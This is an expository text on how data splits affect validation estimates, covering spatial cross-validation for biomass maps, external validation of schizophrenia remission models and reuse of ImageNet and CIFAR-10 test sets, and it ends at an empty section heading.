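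In *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) studied this problem in maps of forest biomass, the weight of living trees per hectare. Two widely used maps of tropical forests showed opposite regional patterns in central Africa, although the models behind both had good validation scores. The researchers suspected that the validation was at fault, so they built a similar model to test it.

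### Random folds and distant folds

Their data came from inventories of 113 logging concessions in five countries, with 11.8 million trees in more than 190,000 plots. They averaged the plots within one-kilometre squares and dropped squares with too few plots or too little stable forest, which left 28,225 squares. They then used a random forest to predict each square's biomass from nine satellite measurements and 27 climate, terrain and soil variables.

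They first used ordinary ten-fold cross-validation. They then grouped the squares into 44 clusters, none more than 150 km across, and left out one cluster at a time. R² here is the squared correlation between predicted and observed biomass. Errors are in tonnes per hectare, and the average biomass is 296 tonnes per hectare.

| Method | R² | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest, ten random folds | 0.53 | 56.5 |
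| Random forest, 44 spatial folds | 0.14 | 77.5 |
| Predicting the training mean everywhere | – | 82.0 |

With spatial folds, the forest's error was only about 5% lower than that of a model with no predictors at all.

Ploton and colleagues also measured how R² changed with the distance between test and training squares. They left out one square at a time, removed all training squares within a given radius of it, and refitted the model. R² was 0.50 without this buffer, about 0.15 with a buffer of 50 km, and almost zero beyond 100 km. This decline fits the spatial correlation in biomass, which extended to squares about 120 km apart.

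### How a neighbour gives away the answer

Suppose a model uses no ecological information and just copies the biomass of the nearest training square. If biomass in neighbouring squares has a correlation of 0.7, the copied values have an R² of 0.7², or 0.49. Where the nearest training square is so far away that the correlation is zero, R² is also zero.

The random forest seems to have done something similar. Climate and terrain change gradually across a region, so their combined values roughly indicate location. When Ploton and colleagues used the predictors to estimate each square's coordinates, the typical error was only about 25 km. A random forest given only the coordinates predicted biomass about as well as the one with all 36 predictors, at every buffer distance.

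They found the same pattern in a published world map of nematode worms. The map's model used 73 predictors and reached an R² of 0.86 under random ten-fold cross-validation, while a model using only coordinates reached 0.80.

A common check is to look for spatial patterns in the model's errors. This check revealed no problem with the biomass model, because the model's predictions already included the spatial pattern. *Structure in your data can undermine your model validations* describes this as the harder kind of overfitting to detect, since it occurs through predictors that are themselves spatially correlated.

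### Blocks and buffers

For blocked cross-validation in space, the steps are:

1. Estimate the distance over which observations resemble each other.
2. Divide the area into blocks larger than that distance.
3. Assign whole blocks to folds.
4. Leave out one fold at a time, as in ordinary cross-validation.

Test cases near the edge of a block can still have close neighbours among the training cases in the next block. Buffers prevent this by removing every training case within a chosen distance of a test case. Repeating the analysis with several distances shows how quickly the model gets worse as the distance grows, but it requires fitting the model many times. Ploton and colleagues needed 16,000 fits for 1,000 test squares and 16 distances.

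A wide buffer also shrinks the training set, which can raise the error even without any spatial dependence. *Geospatial embeddings detect old-growth forests but buffered spatial validation narrows their advantage* (2026) controls for this. For each buffer from 0 to 30 km, it also removes the same number of training parcels at random, so any extra loss of accuracy with the buffer comes from distance. The buffers reduced the lead of one set of satellite features over another, so the choice of split can affect a comparison between models as well as the reported error.

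### Repeated readings from the same patients

Suppose a clinic takes five blood pressure readings from each of 100 patients. The patients' usual levels have a standard deviation of 10 points, and each patient's readings vary around their usual level with a standard deviation of 5. The features are age, height and postcode, which are enough to identify a patient but are unrelated to blood pressure. A flexible model learns to predict the average of each patient's training readings.

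If the analyst leaves out one reading at a time, the patient's other four readings stay in the training data. The expected squared error is 5² + 5²/4 = 31.25, so the typical error is 5.6 points. For a new patient, the model can do no better than predict the overall average, so the expected squared error is about 10² + 5² = 125. The typical error is 11.2 points, twice as large.

Group-wise cross-validation, which leaves out all five of a patient's readings together, gives the second figure. But the first figure is the right one if the clinic only wants to predict further readings from the same 100 patients and their usual levels don't drift.

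### Training on the past

For forecasts, the usual approach is to train on earlier data and test on later data. With ten years of records, an analyst can train on years 1 to 5 and test on year 6, then train on years 1 to 6 and test on year 7, and continue to year 10. The estimate is the average of the five scores. The early models have less training data than the final one, and all the scores come from a single stretch of history.

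When labels take time to form, the training and test periods need a gap between them. If the task is to predict whether a patient will return to hospital within 90 days, the labels from the last 90 days before the test period depend on events inside it, so the analyst should drop those cases from training.

Purged cross-validation, which Marcos López de Prado developed for financial data in 2017, applies the same idea to k-fold splits. Suppose there are 20 days of prices in five folds, and each day's label depends on the next two days. When days 9 to 12 are the test fold, their labels use prices up to day 14. Purging removes days 7, 8, 13 and 14 from training because their labels cover periods that overlap with days 9 to 14. An optional "embargo" removes more days after the test fold, in case events during the fold continue to affect prices.

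This method still trains on data from after the test period, so it doesn't fully imitate a forecast, but it tests on every period. A combinatorial version divides the data into, say, six blocks and tests on each of the 15 possible pairs of blocks. The results can be assembled into five complete test histories, which show how much the score varies.

Ordinary shuffled folds can also work for time series. In 2018, Christoph Bergmeir, Rob Hyndman and Bonsoo Koo showed that k-fold cross-validation is valid for purely autoregressive models, which predict each value from the values just before it, as long as the model's errors are uncorrelated. In their simulations, k-fold cross-validation compared favourably with testing only on the last part of the series.

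Such a model can use the recent past when it makes a real forecast, so using it during testing gives no unfair advantage. Only the unpredictable part of a value could leak from its neighbours, and if the errors are uncorrelated, the neighbours' errors carry no linear information about it. An analyst can check the errors for correlation. This check is more useful here than for the biomass map, where it covered only places close to plots, but the model also had to predict biomass far from any plot.

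### The case against spatial folds

In *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) replied that Ploton and colleagues had misunderstood what validating a map requires. A map covers a fixed set of squares, and its overall error is the average error across them. If surveyors measure a random sample of those squares, each with a known chance of selection, the sample gives a sound estimate of that average. Some sampled squares will be close to training plots, but so is a similar share of the map. The resemblance between neighbours therefore doesn't bias the estimate.

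They argue that without such a sample, spatial folds can be worse than random ones. They tested this on an area of the Amazon basin, treating an existing biomass map as the truth. They drew 500 training squares, fitted a random forest with 28 predictors, and compared each error estimate with the model's error over the whole area. They repeated this 500 times for each of three ways of placing the training squares.

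Random folds gave nearly unbiased error estimates when the training squares were evenly or randomly spread, but underestimated the error when the squares were clustered. Spatial folds overestimated the error in all three cases, and buffers of 350 km exaggerated it severely. When the squares are evenly spread, every place on the map is much closer than 350 km to one of them, so the buffer measures error at distances over which the model never has to predict.

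Spatial folds can also remove every training case with conditions like those in the test area, so the model has to extrapolate. Ploton and colleagues tried to limit this by testing only on squares whose conditions stayed within the range of the remaining training data, but those squares could still have unfamiliar combinations of conditions.

The four researchers who wrote the reply then worked on a larger comparison, *Dealing with clustered samples for assessing map accuracy by cross-validation* (de Bruin, Brus and colleagues, 2022). It used maps of biomass and soil carbon in western Europe and samples of about 5,000 points. One of its five sampling designs copied the layout of the plots in central Africa, including the large gaps between them. With that layout, blocked cross-validation came closest to the true accuracy, and most estimates from the other methods were far too optimistic.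 With the other four designs, blocked cross-validation overstated the error.

For the central African map, the estimate from spatial folds is probably closer to the true error than the estimate from random folds, but Wadoux and colleagues are right that spatial folds are a poor general rule. The map's error depends on how much of it is close to a plot. If half the map had an error of 56.5, as found with random folds, and the other half had an error of 82, as a model with no useful predictors would, the error for the whole map would be about 70.

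### Matching the distances

That suggests choosing folds whose test distances resemble the distances on the map. Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues (2024), in *kNNDM CV*, do this as follows:

1. Measure the distance from each place on the map to its nearest training plot.
2. Create many candidate divisions into k folds, from a few large clusters of plots to many small ones.
3. For each division, measure the distance from each left-out plot to the nearest plot still in training.
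4. Keep the division whose distances best match those from step 1.

If the plots are not clustered relative to the places being mapped, the method uses random folds. In simulations on the Iberian Peninsula with 100 plots, it gave reasonably accurate estimates for all five sampling patterns. The estimates were closer to the true error when the distances matched more closely. An earlier leave-one-out version was about as accurate, but with 4,000 strongly clustered plots it took 4.8 days, compared with 1.2 minutes for the new method.

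In *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026) reran the Amazon experiment with two more sampling designs. Distance matching was reliable for random, biased and clustered samples. But when the model had to predict for a separate region, even spatial and distance-matched folds gave estimates that were too optimistic, because the region had conditions that no fold could reproduce. They recommend limiting both the map and its reported accuracy to places that resemble the training data.

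### When the missing places are different

Places without data can be close to the sampled ones and still be harder to predict. Zaytar, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *Crop Mapping Evaluation under Sampling Bias*, tested this in five European regions with records of the crop on every parcel that farmers declared. They drew samples of 1,000 labelled parcels in ways that imitated field surveys, such as skipping small fields or staying within one pilot area. The classifier had to separate each region's most common crop from all others.

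The table shows how much each method overestimated the true score under the survey practice that caused the most problems in each region. The score is macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives both classes equal weight. Negative numbers are underestimates.

| Region | Random folds | 5 km blocks | Distance-matched | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaucluse | 0.170 | 0.166 | 0.158 | 0.067 |
| Goriška | 0.192 | 0.181 | 0.186 | 0.058 |
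| Bouches-du-Rhône | 0.111 | 0.031 | −0.035 | −0.032 |
| Hérault | 0.119 | 0.115 | 0.118 | 0.010 |
| Osnabrück | 0.026 | 0.010 | 0.024 | 0.004 |

In Goriška and Hérault, the survey oversampled large fields. Blocking and distance matching barely helped there because they only rearrange the labelled parcels, few of which are small.

The weighted method keeps random folds but counts some test parcels more than others. A second model estimates the probability q that a parcel with given satellite features belongs to the labelled sample rather than to a random sample of the region. The parcel's weight is (1 − q)/q, which is 1 when q = 0.5 and 9 when q = 0.1.

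Relying on a few heavily weighted parcels makes the estimate noisier. In the settings in the table, the 1,000 weighted labels gave only as much precision as 48 to 95 equally weighted ones. Across all the regions and survey habits, weighting cut the average bias from 0.053 to 0.016, but the typical error of a single estimate fell only from 0.057 to 0.043. Zaytar and colleagues chose regions where they expected large biases, so the differences may be smaller elsewhere.

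Weighting can also lower an estimated error. Brenning and Suesse (2026), in *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction*, mapped nitrogen dioxide across Germany from 503 monitoring stations, half of them in the most densely populated 2% of the country. Unweighted cross-validation therefore gives too much influence to cities, where pollution is harder to predict. Weighting the stations to match the whole country typically gave error estimates 15% to 35% lower than other methods.

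The true error of the German map is unknown, but in simulations with a known true error, weighting by both distance and local conditions gave nearly unbiased estimates. Matching distances alone worked for clustered samples but not for samples that favoured certain conditions. Brenning and Suesse contrast their approach with a 2025 method by Wang and co-workers, which weights test cases by how much they differ from the training data. That method emphasises difficult predictions and is not designed to estimate the average error over a particular map.

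### Choosing a split

The data should be split so that each left-out case is about as far from the training data, in space, time and conditions, as the cases the finished model will have to predict.

| Intended use | Suitable split |
|---|---|
| Map an area with evenly or randomly spread plots | Random folds |
| Map an area with clustered plots | Distance-matched folds, with weights if some conditions are under-represented |
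| Predict for a new region | Leave out whole regions |
| Predict for new patients | Leave out whole patients |
| Predict later readings from known patients | Train on each patient's earlier readings and test on later ones |
| Forecast | Train on the past, with a gap as long as the labels take to form |

If a model will be used in conditions unlike any in the data, such as a forest type with no plots, no split or weighting can reproduce those conditions, and someone has to collect new measurements.

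## Predicting schizophrenia treatment outcomes in new trials

External validation means testing a finished model on data collected elsewhere, later or by other people. For medical models, those data usually have to come from other hospitals or clinical trials. External validation is uncommon because clinical data are expensive and hard to obtain. In *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues (2024) used data from five similar trials to compare a model's cross-validated score in one trial with its score in another.

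### Five trials of antipsychotic drugs

The five trials enrolled people with schizophrenia between 2004 and 2009 at 194 sites on four continents, and randomly assigned them to an antipsychotic drug or a placebo. One company, Janssen, funded all the trials, and they all used the same 30-item symptom scale. Chekroud and colleagues chose them because they were so comparable.

The task was to use information collected at the start to predict whether a patient would be in remission after four weeks. Remission here means that none of eight core symptoms is worse than mild.

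| Trial | Patients | In remission after four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Adults, first episode | 321 | 47% |
| Adults, chronic illness (first trial) | 430 | 30% |
| Adults, chronic illness (second trial) | 481 | 32% |
| Older adults | 99 | 24% |
| Teenagers | 182 | 32% |

The 217 predictors included age, psychiatric history, symptom ratings, blood and urine tests, and the assigned treatment. The main model was an elastic net, a regression that shrinks its weights and can set many of them to zero. Chekroud and colleagues compared 400 combinations of its two penalty settings, using ten repeats of ten-fold cross-validation, and kept the combination with the highest AUC. They had registered the outcome and the cross-validation plan in 2016, before getting access to the data.

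The researchers scored the models by balanced accuracy, which is the average of a model's accuracy among patients in remission and its accuracy among the other patients. A model that ignores the predictors would score 50% on average, however common remission is.

### From 72% to 54%

| Test | Number of tests | Average balanced accuracy | Range | Significantly above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the patients used to fit the model | 5 | 72% | 66–77% | 5 |
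| Cross-validation within one trial | 5 | 60% | 56–67% | 3 |
| Model from one trial, tested in another | 20 | 54% | 48–61% | 3 |
| Model from four trials, tested in the fifth | 5 | 54% | 50–58% | 2 |

The models scored 12 points lower under cross-validation than on the patients they were trained on, and another 6 points lower on patients from a different trial. Training on four pooled trials, with between 1,032 and 1,414 patients, didn't help. The pattern was the same with random forests and with other definitions of a good outcome.

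Chekroud and colleagues' description of the models as no better than chance outside their own trial is slightly too strong. The five pooled models were each tested on different patients, so the standard error of their average score is at most about 1.7 points. That average, 54%, is more than two standard errors above 50%, but a model this weak is no use for choosing a treatment.

The 60% is probably a little too high as well. The penalty settings were chosen using the same cross-validation that produced the reported score, as in the search through 124 classifiers. If the scores of the 400 combinations had a correlation of 0.9, picking the highest could add about 3 points in trials of these sizes. The real effect was probably smaller, because the settings were chosen by AUC rather than balanced accuracy. Random folds also put patients from the same hospital in both the training and test data,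 which may have raised the score.

### Patients, measurements and the link to the outcome

Cross-validation within one trial can't show how well a model will perform in another, because all the folds share recruitment rules, a treatment protocol and training for the people who rate symptoms. A model can't learn the effects of these factors because they don't vary between patients in the trial.

A small example separates three kinds of change. Suppose half the patients in a trial have mild symptoms at the start and half have severe ones. Remission follows in 60% of the mild cases and 20% of the severe ones, so the model predicts remission for mild cases only. Three new trials each differ from the first in one respect:

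- **Patients:** only 10% of cases are mild.
- **Measurement:** raters put a quarter of each group in the wrong category.
- **Link:** mild and severe cases both have a 40% chance of remission, perhaps because the treatment is different.

| Trial | Remission if rated mild | Remission if rated severe | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 20% | 70% | 71% |
| Different patients | 60% | 20% | 78% | 60% |
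| Different measurement | 50% | 30% | 60% | 60% |
| Different link | 40% | 40% | 50% | 50% |

When the patients are different, ordinary accuracy rises because the model is right more often about severe cases, but balanced accuracy falls to 60% because the model now identifies only a quarter of the patients who go into remission. Balanced accuracy is also 60% when the measurements are different instead, so you can't tell from that score alone which change caused the drop.

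The remedy depends on what has changed. If only the mix of patients has changed, an analyst can calculate the new accuracy from the original data by giving mild cases a weight of 0.2 and severe cases 1.8, much as Zaytar and colleagues reweighted crop parcels. If the measurements have changed, the analyst needs a common rating procedure or a correction. If the link between patients' characteristics and outcomes has changed, the analyst can't detect this from the original data and needs outcomes from the new trial.

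All three kinds of change occur in practice. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of 104 models for cardiovascular disease. The models' median AUC was 0.76 in the data used to develop them and 0.64 in new data. Adjusting for differences between the patients raised the AUC in new data to 0.68, so about a third of the drop occurred because the new patients were more alike.

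In another of their examples, a model detected hip fractures from X-rays with an AUC of 0.78 on a random test set. The AUC fell to 0.67 when researchers matched patients with and without fractures on age, sex, pain and similar characteristics, and to 0.52 when they also matched the scanner and other details of how the hospital handled the scan. The model had apparently relied on these details, and a random split can't show this because they predict fractures equally well in the training and test sets.

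The link can also change over time. EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths after heart surgery, overestimated mortality in Britain and Ireland by a growing margin between 2001 and 2011. Actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, while the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. Its AUC showed no steady decline. A model can therefore keep its discrimination (its ability to rank patients by risk) while losing its calibration (the agreement between predicted and observed risks).

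### Too many predictors

Differences between trials may not be the main reason for the poor results in schizophrenia. In *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning*, Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2025) suspected that 217 predictors were too many for so few patients. They used 18 placebo-controlled trials from the same data archive, including the original five.

First they mixed the patients from all the trials and randomly drew training and test sets of the same sizes as in the pooled analysis, so differences between trials could not explain a poor score. With 33 predictors (the 30 symptom ratings, age, sex and treatment), the elastic net had an average balanced accuracy of 58%. When they added 184 columns of simulated noise, its accuracy fell to 54%, the same as in the pooled analysis. For random forests, adding 104 noise columns reduced balanced accuracy from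 61% to 53%.

They then left out each of the 18 trials in turn. In 16 cases, the score was within the range expected from random splits of the same size. A combination of five learners reached 63% on randomly chosen patients when trained on 4,384 others, and 68% in three further trials that had no placebo group. Hieronymus and colleagues consider even these figures far from clinically useful.

Their experiment shows that surplus predictors alone can produce a score of 54%, but it doesn't explain the 60% from cross-validation within single trials. Those models used all 217 predictors and trained on at most about 430 patients, so if surplus predictors were the only problem, they should have scored below 54%. Some of the difference may come from tuning. The rest suggests that the models had found patterns that held within one trial but not in the others. Hieronymus and colleagues accept that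 differences between trials may have contributed, but they don't think these differences make useful prediction impossible.

### Models that did transfer

In *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications*, Coutts, Mena and colleagues (2025) had more success with two other trials, one providing 594 patients with established schizophrenia and the other 323 patients in a first episode. They used nested cross-validation to predict remission after three months, then tested each model in the other trial.

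| Model developed on | Balanced accuracy, own trial | Balanced accuracy, other trial |
|---|---|---|
| Established schizophrenia | 69.0% | 63.5% |
| First episode | 62.4% | 65.7% |

The first-episode model did better in the other trial than in its own, so external scores are not always lower than internal ones. The two groups were also very different, with remission rates of 30.5% and 67.8%. But models that predicted a 25% reduction in symptoms failed in the other trial, and the established-schizophrenia model's probabilities were less accurate there, with their average gap from the observed frequencies rising from 0.16 to 0.23.

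Predictions of remission may transfer better because remission depends on a fixed threshold. A patient who starts close to the threshold is more likely to cross it in any trial. Coutts and colleagues argue that their model uses more than initial severity, since it did best among patients who started with moderate symptoms. Even in those groups, its balanced accuracy was only 60% to 62%, and it was 50% to 57% among the mildest and most severe cases. Much of the overall 69% therefore probably came from how ill the patients were at the start.

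Results for depression are similar. In *Generalizability of Treatment Outcome Prediction Across Antidepressant Treatment Trials in Depression*, Zhukovsky, Trivedi and colleagues (2025) report substantial transfer between two trials with 363 patients in total. In *Generalizability of clinical prediction models in mental health*, Richter, Emden and colleagues (2025) tested a model with five features on nine outside samples. The correlation between predicted and actual severity ranged from 0.48 to 0.73. However, the model estimates how depressed a patient is now, which is easier than predicting the effect of treatment.

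### Leaving out one site at a time

When a dataset covers several hospitals, regions or trials, an analyst can do group-wise cross-validation by leaving out one of them at a time. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) calls this internal-external cross-validation and recommends it because the final model can still use all the data.

Cross-validation that leaves out whole sites or regions also shows how much performance varies from place to place. The developers of a model for patients with covid-19 had 74,944 cases from nine UK regions. When they left out each region in turn, the AUC was always between 0.75 and 0.77. In *Intelligent diagnosis of major depressive disorder with edge convolution and contrastive learning*, a classifier of brain scans from ten sites was 67.8% accurate in ordinary cross-validation and 66.2% accurate when whole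 sites were left out.

Training a model on data from more sites can make it easier to transfer. In *Evaluating the generalisability of region-naïve machine learning algorithms*, a study of epilepsy diagnosis, models trained on one site always did worse at a new site than at their own. With more training sites, scores rose at new sites and fell at the training sites, until they were slightly higher at the new sites.

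Sites in one dataset often share a protocol, a sponsor and a time period, so testing a model on a left-out site is usually easier than testing it on a new study. Coutts and colleagues held out 83 patients from seven sites in the established-schizophrenia trial. Their model had a balanced accuracy of 72.6% on these patients, compared with 63.5% in the other trial. Even the five antipsychotic trials, which shared a sponsor and symptom scale, probably differ less from each other than from ordinary clinics.

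### How much one external test can settle

A hospital needs a model that works for its own patients, so failure in another country doesn't make the model useless where it was built. Chekroud and colleagues suggest testing on later patients from the same setting as a limited but practical option. Local usefulness is a weak defence of their models, though, because two of the five were not significantly better than chance even within the trial they were built on.

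Even a model that performs well in one new place may perform worse in another. Van Calster and colleagues cite a model for predicting covid-19 deaths that researchers tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. Its AUC averaged 0.77, but given the variation between groups, its AUC in a new group could plausibly be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.87. Van Calster and colleagues recommend testing a model in many places, checking it locally before use and monitoring it afterwards.

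External tests also need enough patients. As a rule of thumb, Van Calster and colleagues suggest at least 100 to 200 cases in the less common outcome group. The trials of teenagers and older adults had only 58 and 24 patients in remission. With 24, a 95% interval for balanced accuracy can extend about 11 percentage points either side of the estimate, which is too wide to distinguish a model that scores 54% from one that scores 60%.

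Some journals won't publish a new model without an external validation. Collins and colleagues call this policy "outdated and misinformed" because it encourages researchers to set aside part of a small dataset and label it external. They used data from 20,207 trauma patients to simulate the effects of random splitting. In small samples, a 70/30 split gave AUC estimates that varied widely and were too low on average. Fitting the model to the whole sample and using the bootstrap to correct its training score gave estimates closer to the true value. Splitting by hospital or year also wastes data, and it prevents researchers from modelling how outcomes vary between places or over time.

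They advise developers to use all the data, estimate performance by resampling, and leave external validation to later studies, each aimed at a particular group of future patients. If the original dataset is large and represents those patients well, an immediate external test may be unnecessary.

*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a checklist for judging medical prediction models. It covers the risk of bias in a performance estimate separately from whether the study's patients, predictors and outcome suit the intended use, so a study can do well on one and badly on the other.

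Most clinical prediction models are still not tested on external data. *Methodological guidance on clinical prediction models in mental health research* (Costa, de Sousa and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 22 studies published in 2022 and 2023. Only four used external data, and five reported no test on separate patients. About a third of the studies in *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury*, a review of models for intensive care, included an external test. Where internal and external results could be compared directly, the AUC was often 0.05 to 0.1 lower on the external data.

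## Fixed test sets for image classifiers and language models

Developers of large image and language models, unlike most clinical researchers, usually have enough data to set some aside for testing. They score each model on one fixed test set instead of using cross-validation because training the same model many times would take too much computation.

### Cost and precision

Fitting a model ten times takes a fraction of a second for a regression on 100 patients, but it is prohibitively expensive for a language model whose training occupies thousands of processors for months.

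Cross-validation also adds little when the test set is large. At an accuracy of 75%, the standard error is 4.3 percentage points with 100 test cases, 0.43 with 10,000 and 0.19 with 50,000. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, researchers usually report accuracy on the 50,000 images of its validation set. Cross-validation tests on every case, which matters much more with 100 cases than with 50,000. A fixed test set also measures the error of the fitted model itself.

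These standard errors assume that nobody used the test cases to build the model. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) says that the test set should ideally stay in a "vault" until the end of the analysis. But thousands of researchers test models on the same public benchmark for years and build on whichever scored best.

### How reuse can inflate a score

Testing many models inflates the best score only slightly if the test set is large and the models don't depend on earlier scores. Suppose 1,000 classifiers guess at random on 10,000 yes-or-no questions. Each score has a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, so the best score will be about 51.6%.

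Reusing a test set does more harm when analysts use the scores to build the next model. Suppose an analyst reverses the answers of every classifier that scored below 50% and then takes a majority vote of all 1,000. Each classifier now agrees with the test labels about 50.4% of the time, and the vote combines these small advantages. The vote's expected score is about 60%, although its true accuracy is still 50%.

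*Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), another textbook, calls this adaptive overfitting. It recommends keeping several test sets, so that the old test set can become a validation set after each round of a benchmark. Choosing among candidates within one project has the same effect on a smaller scale.

### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

By 2019, researchers had been competing on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, for almost ten years. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked the results by building a new test set for each dataset, following the original procedures as closely as they could.

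For CIFAR-10, researchers drew 2,000 images from the same source as the original dataset, matching its mix of search keywords within each class. Two of the researchers labelled the images, following the instructions given to the paid students who had labelled the original.

For ImageNet, Recht and colleagues collected photographs that users had uploaded to Flickr, a photo-sharing site, at about the same time as the original images. Paid workers then looked at grids of 48 images and selected those that showed a named object. At least ten workers saw each image, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. The grids included some original ImageNet images for comparison. For each of the 1,000 classes, the researchers chose ten new images whose selection frequencies matched those of the original images.

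They then tested existing models on the new images:

| Test | Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best model | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet with 110 layers | 93.5% | 85.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features, an older method | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| ImageNet | Best model | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| ImageNet | ResNet with 152 layers | 78.3% | 67.0% |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% |

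Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by about 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The ImageNet drop equaled roughly five years of progress. Chance can't explain drops this large, because a 95% confidence interval for accuracy on 10,000 images extends at most one percentage point either side.

However, the models' ranking hardly changed. The best CIFAR-10 model stayed in first place, and the best ImageNet model fell only to third. Each extra percentage point of accuracy on the original test corresponded to about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test.

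### Overfitting or harder images

Apart from chance, the drop could have occurred because the models had overfitted to the original test images or because the new images were harder. Overfitting should affect later models more, because their developers had more earlier scores to learn from. But Recht and colleagues found that later and better models lost fewer points. They concluded that overfitting was an unlikely cause, though they couldn't rule out a form that lowers every model's score by about the same amount.

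The smaller losses of the best models don't show that those models are more robust. A model with 98% accuracy has few borderline cases to lose, so the same increase in difficulty costs it fewer points. Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of this, in which every image has a difficulty and every classifier a skill, and accuracy depends on the gap between the two:

accuracy = Φ( (skill − average difficulty) / √(1 + variance of difficulty) )

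Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a number of standard deviations into a probability. Its inverse converts accuracies into standard deviations. On that scale, the best CIFAR-10 model and the random features both lost 0.45, as we would expect if the new images were equally harder for every model. On ImageNet, the best model lost 0.36 and AlexNet lost 0.31. That small difference could come from slight overfitting, or from the new images varying slightly more in difficulty.

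There is direct evidence that the choice of images matters. Recht and colleagues made three ImageNet test sets from the same pool of correctly labelled photographs:

| How they chose the images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Highest frequencies in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

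The original images had an average selection frequency of 0.71 in the same experiment. Recht and colleagues also tried retuning the models, training on part of the new test set, and running cross-validation, but none of these explained the size of the drop. As with the schizophrenia trials, cross-validation on the original data can't reproduce a difference that no fold contains.

### Noise in the selection frequencies

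The new images were much harder to classify, even though their selection frequencies appeared to match those of the original images. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop in accuracy to noise in those frequencies.

They explain the problem with two piles of coins, one of rigged coins that always land heads and one of fair coins. Someone flips every coin ten times and matches the rigged coins with the fair coins that landed heads every time. The matched coins have identical records, but the fair ones are still fair, and only new flips can reveal the difference.

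The original ImageNet images had already passed a quality filter, while the new candidates came from a pool with many unclear images. If seven of ten workers select an image from the unfiltered pool, the share of all workers who would select it is probably lower than 70%, because some unclear images get high counts by chance. For an original image with the same count, that share is probably higher. In a simple model by Engstrom and colleagues, choosing new images to match the originals' selection frequencies, as measured with n workers, gives a mixture of the two populations. A share of n/(n + α + β) is distributed like the original images and the rest like the unfiltered pool. In their illustration the model's parameters α and β are both 2, so with ten workers 29% of the chosen images are no better than unfiltered ones.

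Engstrom and colleagues measured the frequencies again, with 40 workers per image. The average frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, so the two sets were not matched. Reweighting the new images by these frequencies reduced the accuracy drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Frequencies from 40 workers are still somewhat noisy, and correcting for this noise with a statistical model reduced the drop to 3.6 points, with a margin of 1.5.

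If this correction is right, overfitting can explain at most about 3.6 points of the average ImageNet drop, and other differences between the two sets of images may account for some of those points. The mistake resembles choosing genes before splitting the data, because in both cases researchers selected on a noisy measurement and then used the same measurement to judge the selection.

### Kaggle's hidden test data

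A cleaner test of overfitting needs old and new test cases from exactly the same population, which Kaggle competitions provide. During a competition, teams see their scores on one part of the test data, the public leaderboard, and can keep adjusting their models. The final ranking uses another part, on which they have never been scored.

Roelofs and co-workers compared the two sets of scores in 2019. According to *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021), their study covered a hundred competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) reports that the public scores predicted the final rankings remarkably well, even though thousands of teams may take part in one competition.

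This is better evidence than the rebuilt ImageNet because the new cases here are no harder than the old ones. But it doesn't show that reusing small test sets is safe.

Recht and colleagues suggest two reasons why reuse caused so little overfitting. Researchers focus mostly on results that beat the record, so they take less information from the test set than the analyst with 1,000 guessing classifiers did. The models they try are also similar to one another and make many of the same errors, which limits how much their scores can differ by chance. Schneider and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that overfitting through reuse is harder when there are many classes, as in ImageNet.

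### The reusable hold-out

It is also possible to limit what an analyst can learn from a test set. In 2015 Cynthia Dwork and colleagues described a method called Thresholdout, and *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) sets out its guarantees. The analyst works freely with a training set, while a program keeps the hold-out set hidden and answers questions about it:

1. Choose a threshold, such as 3 percentage points, and a budget, such as 100.
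2. The analyst submits a model, and the program computes its average score on the training set and on the hold-out set.
3. If the two scores differ by less than the threshold, give or take some random noise, the program returns the training score.
4. If they differ by more, the program returns the hold-out score with a little noise added and reduces the budget by one.
5. When the budget reaches zero, the program stops answering.

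In step 3, the analyst learns only that the two scores roughly agree. In step 4, the noise hides the influence of any single hold-out case. This idea comes from differential privacy, which protects people's records in a database. The analyst can therefore ask a very large number of questions, as long as few of them draw on the budget.

This method would prevent the majority vote of random guessers from appearing better than chance. With 10,000 cases in each set, a guesser's two scores typically differ by 0.7 points, so the program nearly always returns the training score. The analyst can then adapt the vote only to the training set, where it scores about 60%, compared with about 50% on the hold-out set. This 10-point gap exceeds the threshold, so the program reports roughly 50%.

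Ordinary cross-validation doesn't offer this protection, because an analyst who cross-validates one model after another is reusing the same cases. However, the reusable hold-out works only if the test labels stay secret, and the added noise is tolerable only if the hold-out set is large.

### Test questions in the training text

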